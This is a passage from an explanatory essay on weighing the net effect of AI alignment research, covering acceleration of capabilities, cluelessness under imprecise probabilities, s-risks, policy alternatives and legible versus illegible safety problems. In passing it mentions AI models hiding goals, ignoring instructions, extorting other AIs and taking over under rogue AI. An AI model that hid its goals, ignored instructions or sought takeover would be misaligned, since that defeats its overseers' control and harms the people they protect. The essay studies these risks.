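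The researcher's chance of success isn't in the table because it can't change the sign of the total. Every term is multiplied by the 5% chance that she produces a usable method, so if the chance is 1%, every term shrinks by a factor of five and the total falls to 0.9 ppm. A brilliant researcher with a 20% chance would do 17 ppm of good. But if the expected acceleration were half a day at a 5% chance of success, the brilliant researcher would do 27 ppm of harm. Defenders and critics who disagree about whether a line of work will succeed are therefore disagreeing about the size of its effect, not about whether it helps.

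The example can help two people find out which of these disputes they are having, but it can't settle any of them because all its numbers are guesses. A funder who hears that a project is harmful can ask the critic to fill in the same seven or eight numbers, and then focus on the one that differs most from the funder's own.

### Work that does nothing and work that does harm

Christiano has argued that people worry too much about harmful side effects. He thinks that for someone making a serious effort to do good, the possibility that the work doesn't matter is usually far more important than the possibility that it does net harm. He reasons that changing the world a lot tends to take a lot of effort, so people seldom do it by accident. When others describe a large accidental harm, he mostly finds the numbers implausible and suspects a big quantitative error.

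He also compares the sizes of the two fields. Even if he worked full-time on making AI more capable, he would be a small part of that effort, but he is a much larger part of the alignment work that would not get done if AI arrived sooner. Suppose that 1,000 people work on alignment and 100,000 on capabilities, and that a year of either group's work changes the risk by one percentage point, in opposite directions. The average alignment researcher then lowers the risk by 10 ppm a year, and the average capabilities researcher raises it by 0.1 ppm. Someone who did the work of an average researcher in both fields would therefore do a hundred times more good than harm.

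The researcher can use this to check her acceleration term. A tenth of a day is 1/7,300 of two years, so she is assuming that her project speeds up AI as much as 14 average members of a capabilities field of 100,000. The equivalent would be 35 people at the break-even point and nearly 70 at half a day. Even 14 seems like a lot for a side effect, so 0.1 day may be too high.

But the check relies on averages, and a few alignment researchers, including Christiano by his own account, have been far from average. One reply to his argument was that people who worry about AI safety, if they are right, understand something important about AI's development that most of the field has missed, so they could move the field much more than their numbers suggest. RLHF looks like an example. The comparison of field sizes works better for a researcher whose method resembles many others than for one with a new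 idea.

Another objection was that people started AI research to do something useful, and it ended up with a serious chance of doing enormous harm. Related projects may share that problem, so harm is worth looking for more carefully here than in most fields. Christiano partly agrees. He supports paying particular attention to harm in a field that can easily cause it, and he makes an exception for people who seek political power or try to undermine someone else's plans. He would also feel differently if alignment work weren't helping much, though he says he'd then have a more important reason to stop.

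When someone asked how his own research might turn out to have been bad for the world, he listed several possibilities in rough order of plausibility, and acceleration came last. The first was that he might have crowded out people who would have done better work. He might also have persuaded others of wrong conclusions. If he is 80% confident about something and convinces people of it, there is a 20% chance that he has pushed them in the wrong direction. Further down the list, his work might have made irresponsible projects look respectable, or made people less worried than they should be.

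The researcher's estimate accounts for the chance that someone else finds her method, but it omits crowding out, the loss of the different project that her grant would otherwise have paid for. If that project would have achieved 60% as much, her grant adds only 40% of 4.3 ppm, or 1.7 ppm.

### When even the sign is unclear

Christiano guesses that about half of all well-intentioned actions make the world worse in the end, because of consequences that nobody could have predicted. If the researcher takes a job in another city, different people will meet, different children will be born, and one of them might start a war in 2090. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that this kind of ignorance, which she calls simple, doesn't stop us from estimating an action's expected impact. The researcher has no more reason to think her move will cause a war than prevent one, so the two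 possibilities cancel out and she can ignore both.

Greaves thinks *complex cluelessness* is a real problem. It occurs when we have specific reasons to expect an action to have good long-run effects, other specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Alignment research fits this description well because it makes AI systems safer but also brings them sooner, and nobody knows how many days of acceleration a given gain in safety is worth.

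One response is to do the arithmetic anyway and choose whatever comes out best in expectation. Gregory Lewis (2023) reports in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that Greaves allows that this may be correct in the end but thinks something deeper is going on. Andreas Mogensen, another philosopher, calls doing the arithmetic the naive response. He doubts that a single number or probability distribution can reasonably summarise such deep uncertainty, even about a charity that prevents malaria.

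#### One probability or many

The alternative is to use *imprecise* probabilities. A person keeps every assignment of probabilities that seems reasonable, rather than choosing one, and calculates the expected value under each.

Suppose the researcher thinks the acceleration is either 0.1 day, which gives 4.3 ppm, or 0.5 day, which gives −6.7 ppm. With precise probabilities, she has to assign a probability to each, and the project is worth doing as long as she gives the half-day less than about a 39% chance. With imprecise probabilities, she might say that, given her evidence, the chance of the half-day could be anything from 10% to 60%. The expected total then ranges from 3.2 to −2.3 ppm.

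To decide with such a range, she could use the *maximality rule*, which ranks one option above another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability assignment she considers reasonable. Neither the project nor doing nothing meets that condition when compared with the other, so the rule gives her no reason to prefer either. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, uses the rule to argue that many of effective altruism's priority rankings conflict with apparently reasonable assumptions about how to act under uncertainty.

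#### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends this to *unawareness*, which means that many consequences of an action haven't occurred to us in any detail, or at all. The researcher may know the category "misaligned AI takes over", but it covers an enormous number of different futures, and she can't say exactly how good or bad they are on average. Her work might also have consequences that fall outside every category she knows.

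DiGiovanni points out that the possibilities we've already discovered are a biased sample, which makes them an unreliable guide to the ones we haven't. People who like to act will think of more ways in which acting helps, and fewer in which it backfires, than people who dislike risk. The possibilities people think of also depend on what they read and whom they talk to. The researcher's list of side effects, for example, consists mostly of things that people on a few internet forums happened to find interesting.

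He illustrates the problem with work on *AI control*, which tries to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned. He divides the future into four categories, guesses how the work changes the probability of each, and multiplies by its value. In one of his cases the work makes a takeover by rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely, a future shaped by benevolent humans 1 point more likely, a future shaped by malevolent humans 0.1 point more likely and everything else 0.9 point more likely. With values of 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the result is

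$$-0.02 \times 0.7 + 0.01 \times 2 + 0.001 \times (-0.2) + 0.009 \times 0 = +0.0058$$

If the benevolent human future is worth 0.2 instead of 2, and nothing else changes, the result is −0.0122. DiGiovanni says he chose the numbers arbitrarily, and that this is his point, because nobody has good grounds for narrower ranges.

The second result implies that a future run by rogue AI is worth more than three times as much as one run by kind people. That may look absurd, but it is less absurd for somebody who cares equally about all beings in the universe, including AI systems and any aliens, and who isn't sure what humans would do with several galaxies. This question doesn't affect the researcher's estimate, which counts only the probability of a catastrophe for humanity. If she cares mainly about people living now and their children, she can reject the 0.2 without much thought.

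She can't dismiss DiGiovanni's argument so easily, though, because he distinguishes between two ways an intervention can fail. *Outcome robustness* requires that the outcome she aims for is better, and *implementation robustness* requires that her work makes that outcome more likely without doing more damage elsewhere. Her estimate assumes outcome robustness. The arguments about acceleration and complacency are reasons to doubt implementation robustness, and they would worry her even if she cared about nobody outside her own country.

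DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a summary that shares its title with Greaves's paper, states the whole argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need to argue that it has better expected consequences overall, in the judgement of an idealised version of ourselves who could add them all up.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we can't say which action that idealised self would choose.
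3. Our understanding is in fact that coarse.

It follows that impartial altruism gives nobody a reason to choose any action over any other. Honesty, compassion and other values can still guide people, but believing that their research lowers existential risk would no longer be a sufficient reason to do it.

#### The replies

The simplest reply is that the unknown effects cancel out, as they do in simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni answers that they are no longer symmetric once we learn of a new consideration, because it is evidence about what else we may have missed. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that no reasonable range of probabilities is wide enough to undermine the case for reducing AI risk. DiGiovanni thinks they understate how often such work might backfire.

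In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum invited people to criticize his argument during *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (EA Forum, 2026). It received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, saw promise in the winning entries but didn't significantly change their minds.

Elliott Thornley won first prize for arguing that someone who uses imprecise probabilities can still rule out many options. Suppose alignment work is worth 10 and policy work 0 under one reasonable set of probabilities, and the reverse under another. A badly planned mixture of the two is worth 4 under both. The mixture is never the best option, and tossing a coin between alignment and policy is worth 5 under both, so we can rule out the mixture. Thornley suggests excluding such options and choosing one that is uniquely best under some reasonable set of probabilities.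 Jesse Clifton, the third judge, liked the argument but thought that being best under one set was very weak support for an option. Working for a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one set of probabilities and terrible under another, which would favor leaving to campaign for a pause.

*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, by Magnus Vinding, objects that the maximality rule lets a single outlier block a comparison, although no sharp line separates reasonable probabilities from unreasonable ones. Vinding would rather say that one option is preferable to a certain degree. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. We can use it to compare the researcher's project with doing nothing, which has a value of zero. When only the direct effect is in doubt, the total runs from −1 to 25 ppm, with a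 midpoint of 12 and a half-width of 13, so the degree is about 0.9. If the acceleration could be anything from 0.02 to 0.5 day, the total runs from about −6.7 to 6.5 ppm and the degree is close to zero. The maximality rule treats these ranges alike because both include zero, but most people would be much more comfortable acting on the range from −1 to 25. Clifton worries that nobody knows where the ranges end, which would make the degree uncertain too.

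Another prize-winning essay defends *bracketing*, which means basing a decision only on the consequences we aren't clueless about. It argues for a version in which we leave aside the people whose fate we can't judge, and an action is better if it is better for someone else and worse for no one else. DiGiovanni found this promising but doubts it will tell people what to do. It wouldn't help the researcher much, since she doesn't know whether her project makes people alive today safer. It might lead her to give up on AI and buy malaria nets, and DiGiovanni suggests that people who reject his first premise because of bracketing should arguably work on nearer-term causes.

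Other entrants questioned whether our understanding is too coarse. *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, by Ben West, attributes unawareness to a shortage of thinking time. When somebody shows him an argument he had missed, he often knew the relevant facts already but hadn't put them together, so his estimates are incomplete because he hasn't had time to think everything through. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, by Jim Buhler, asks where to draw the line between decisions on which we can trust a best guess and those on which we can't. One entrant made a similar point by noting that nobody has listed everything that could go wrong when you eat a sandwich, yet nobody suspends judgement about whether to eat one. DiGiovanni answers that we understand how sandwiches affect the body and have a long record of eating them safely, whereas people trying to improve the far future have often made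 discoveries that reversed their earlier conclusions.

That answer seems right about the far future. It's less clearly right about questions like whether a training method will reduce deception in the next generation of models, where researchers can test their guesses within a year. The researcher's estimate depends on both kinds of question. She may be justified in using a best guess for the chance that her method works and still be clueless about the value of a day's delay.

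She can also try to narrow the range before committing. Suppose she gives the half-day of acceleration a 20% chance. If she starts without finding out more, the project is worth about 2.1 ppm. If she could first learn the true figure, and drop the project if it was the half-day, she would have an 80% chance of a project worth 4.3 ppm, or 3.4 ppm in expectation. The information is therefore worth 1.3 ppm, which is more than the whole policy term. She won't get a definite answer, but she could learn a good deal by spending a few weeks asking companies what keeps them from selling more agents. Someone who accepts DiGiovanni's argument in full will reply that she can't assign the 20% at all.

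### Outcomes worse than extinction

So far the example has treated all existential catastrophes as equally bad. People who are most concerned about *s-risks*, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, may reach a different conclusion from the same facts.

They argue that nearly aligned AI could be worse than unaligned AI. An AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips has no use for minds that suffer. An AI trained to understand human welfare has the concept of suffering, so a small mistake could lead it to pursue the opposite of what its developers wanted. A programmer's sign error has already caused this in OpenAI's GPT-2, without doing any harm. A hostile AI could also threaten people in order to coerce an AI designed to protect them.

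In a forum discussion of this argument, an alignment researcher who disclosed a conflict of interest compared the problem to darts. The bullseye is very good, some parts of the board are terrible, and a dart that misses the board scores zero. If we were going to miss anyway, improving our aim just enough to hit the board could be a disaster. But the researcher expected developers to hit the board by default, because they will train AI on human concepts whether or not anyone does alignment research. In that case, the researcher thought better aim would be good. The other person in the discussion wasn't convinced that getting closer to the bullseye reduces the danger, even if developers hit the board by default.

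Suppose that, in the invented example, the researcher's method prevents 10 ppm of catastrophes but raises the chance of such a near miss by 0.1 ppm. Somebody who thinks a near miss would be as bad as extinction subtracts 0.1 from the total of 4.3 ppm and gets 4.2 ppm. Somebody who thinks it would be a hundred times worse subtracts the equivalent of 10 ppm and gets −5.7 ppm. The total is zero if a near miss is 43 times as bad as extinction. These people can agree about every probability and still disagree about the project, because they disagree about how bad a near miss would be, and no experiment would settle that.

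Even so, someone who fears extinction and someone who fears suffering might agree on work that prevents sign errors or makes it harder for one AI to extort another. Both would think it good, and the one who fears suffering would think it even better. The alignment researcher in the discussion thought most technical safety work was like this, helpful on some plausible views and harmless on the rest, but the other participant thought hardly any of it was, because reducing one danger so often increases another.

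### What else she could do

A total of 4.3 ppm is a reason to do the project rather than nothing, but anyone with two years to spend has other options. In a 2026 forum comment, one writer argued that most of the impact now lies outside technical research. The writer thought people can do the most good by helping others understand what is happening with AI and what might reduce the danger, or by building tools that help governments and companies coordinate. They agreed that some technical projects deserve a lot more investment, and said that most work in any field, including alignment, is useless. But they considered one more piece of technical alignment work quite unlikely to make a big difference.

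The events of 2026 give this some support. Incidents and evaluations changed what companies did, and alignment methods seem to have changed very little directly. But the researcher shouldn't compare her own estimate, with all its side effects subtracted, with a hopeful story about policy. Suppose that a job as a policy adviser gives her a 1% chance of tipping a decision that changes the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point. That is worth 10 ppm if the decision is always for the better. If there is a 20% chance that she tips it the wrong way, the value falls to

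$$0.01 \times (0.8 - 0.2) \times 0.001 = 0.000006$$

or 6 ppm. Someone else would have taken the job if she hadn't. If that person would have done 70% as well, she adds 1.8 ppm and should stay in research. If the next applicant would have managed only 20%, she adds 4.8 ppm and policy wins narrowly. Since policy jobs often have many qualified applicants, this is likely to matter more than any general claim about which field is better.

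A funder who has investigated many AI-related proposals said he found nearly every one about as likely to do harm as good, and that he mostly ended up funding things like knowledge and talent. The alignment researcher from the darts discussion thought this funder worked mainly on governance, and the researcher wouldn't be surprised if governance projects were more likely to do harm than technical ones. Improving public understanding can also backfire, because not everyone who learns how powerful AI may become concludes that they should be careful with it.

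Work on institutional resilience makes society better able to cope when something goes wrong, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or giving courts the means to check what an AI has done. In the example, such work raises $s$, the chance that politics doesn't ruin a world in which alignment has succeeded. Suppose all alignment work together will prevent catastrophe in 5% of futures. A project that raises $s$ by 0.01 percentage points is then worth 0.05 × 0.0001, or 5 ppm, slightly more than the researcher's method. If alignment achieved nothing, this part of the project's value would be zero, so it makes little sense to move everyone into resilience.

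The defence of technical work is that trying usually beats not trying. The alignment researcher in the darts discussion imagined two equally skilled teams who get an hour to study the rules of a complicated board game. One team spends the hour planning, while the other throws the rulebook away and watches television. The planners might talk themselves into a bad strategy, but they would still be the better bet. By the same reasoning, thinking ahead about AI failures is probably better than not thinking about them. The comparison is less convincing as a defence of publishing a method that companies will sell, because nobody in the board game rewards the teams for starting before they're ready. It also supports policy work as well as technical work, since policy advisers are planning too.

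### Problems that decision-makers can't see

If the researcher decides to stay in alignment, she still has to choose a problem. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a 2025 essay by Wei Dai, proposes a way to choose. A problem is *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it, and so are unlikely to deploy an AI until it is solved. An *illegible* problem is obscure or commonly overlooked, so they may deploy the AI without solving it.

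Dai argues that work on highly legible problems has little value and may do harm. If everyone can see that an AI agent ignores instructions, companies will hold it back until somebody fixes the problem. The fix then removes the last obstacle to deployment, which leaves less time to work on problems nobody has noticed. Work on illegible problems doesn't have this effect. He thinks the most valuable work is making illegible problems legible, because a solution to a problem that decision-makers don't recognise will probably never reach a deployed system.

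So a good project can become harmful halfway through. If a researcher is working on an obscure problem and somebody else makes it famous, her solution may bring deployment forward, and Dai thinks she should be ready to change direction. His examples of obscure problems in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* include concentration of power after AI takes over the economy, the need for AI to be good at philosophy, and people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. A commenter on the post said that alignment work at AI companies is almost by definition work on legible problems, though some people there may be trying to make other problems visible to their colleagues.

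The argument is weakest in assuming that leaders will wait when they can see a problem. Commenters on Dai's essay doubted that they would. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If developers deploy systems despite obvious faults, fixing those faults makes the world safer without bringing deployment forward. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults that anyone could understand, but in May it had continued its hacking tests after an accurate warning.

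Another commenter distrusted any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will react badly. Dai replied that capabilities researchers defend their work the same way, by trusting others to take care of safety. Problems may also often be obscure because they aren't very important, in which case Dai's advice would send scarce talent to the wrong problems. Christiano could also answer, as Dai notes, that work on some legible problems has to come first, as RLHF arguably did. Dai would then ask whether any less legible problems remain that don't need such preparation.

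His distinction can change the researcher's choice even if it is only partly right. Suppose that she could instead work on detecting goals that a model successfully hides. Since companies have less reason to develop or adopt such a method, she lowers the chance of adoption from 40% to 10% and raises the chance that nobody else would find it from 20% to 60%. She assumes one day of acceleration if developers adopt it instead of five, and compensation of 10% instead of 30%. If everything else stays the same, the direct effect falls from 20 to 15 ppm, but the total rises:

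| Term | Following instructions | Detecting hidden goals |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect after politics | 10 ppm | 7.5 ppm |
| Misuse | −1 ppm | −0.75 ppm |
| Better decisions | 1 ppm | 1 ppm |
| Acceleration | −2.7 ppm | −0.1 ppm |
| Compensation | −3 ppm | −0.75 ppm |
| Total | 4.3 ppm | 6.9 ppm |

The more important difference may be how easily the totals turn negative. Detection would have to bring dangerous AI forward by about 51 days after adoption to cancel its benefit, compared with 13 days for the method that makes agents follow instructions. Someone who can't decide between Christiano's guess about RLHF and the commenter's should therefore find detection much safer.

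### Signs that an estimate has gone wrong

The most common sign of a biased estimate is probably that it includes only the indirect effects that favor one side. A critic may count the investment that ChatGPT attracted but leave out the people who began to worry about AI because they used it. A defender may count the students who enter the field after reading her paper but leave out those who go on to build more capable models. Either can reach almost any total by following one chain of consequences for five steps and the other for one.

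People also apply replaceability selectively. If they discount a project's acceleration of AI because somebody else would have done the same work, but give the project full credit for its safety benefits, their estimate is wrong however careful the rest of it is.

Adding up researchers' estimates of their own impact can reveal overestimates. If 1,000 researchers each estimated that they lower the probability of catastrophe by 300 ppm, their estimates would add up to 30 percentage points, three times the entire risk in the example. With diminishing returns, their marginal effects should add up to less than the field's total effect.

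A researcher can easily spend a month estimating whether her method will work and five minutes estimating how much it will accelerate AI development, even though only the second estimate can change the sign of the total. She should be suspicious if every uncertain input favors the job she already has. She can ask a colleague who dislikes the project to fill in the numbers without seeing hers. She can also write down in advance what result would make her stop, and if she can't think of one, she has already decided to continue regardless of the estimate.
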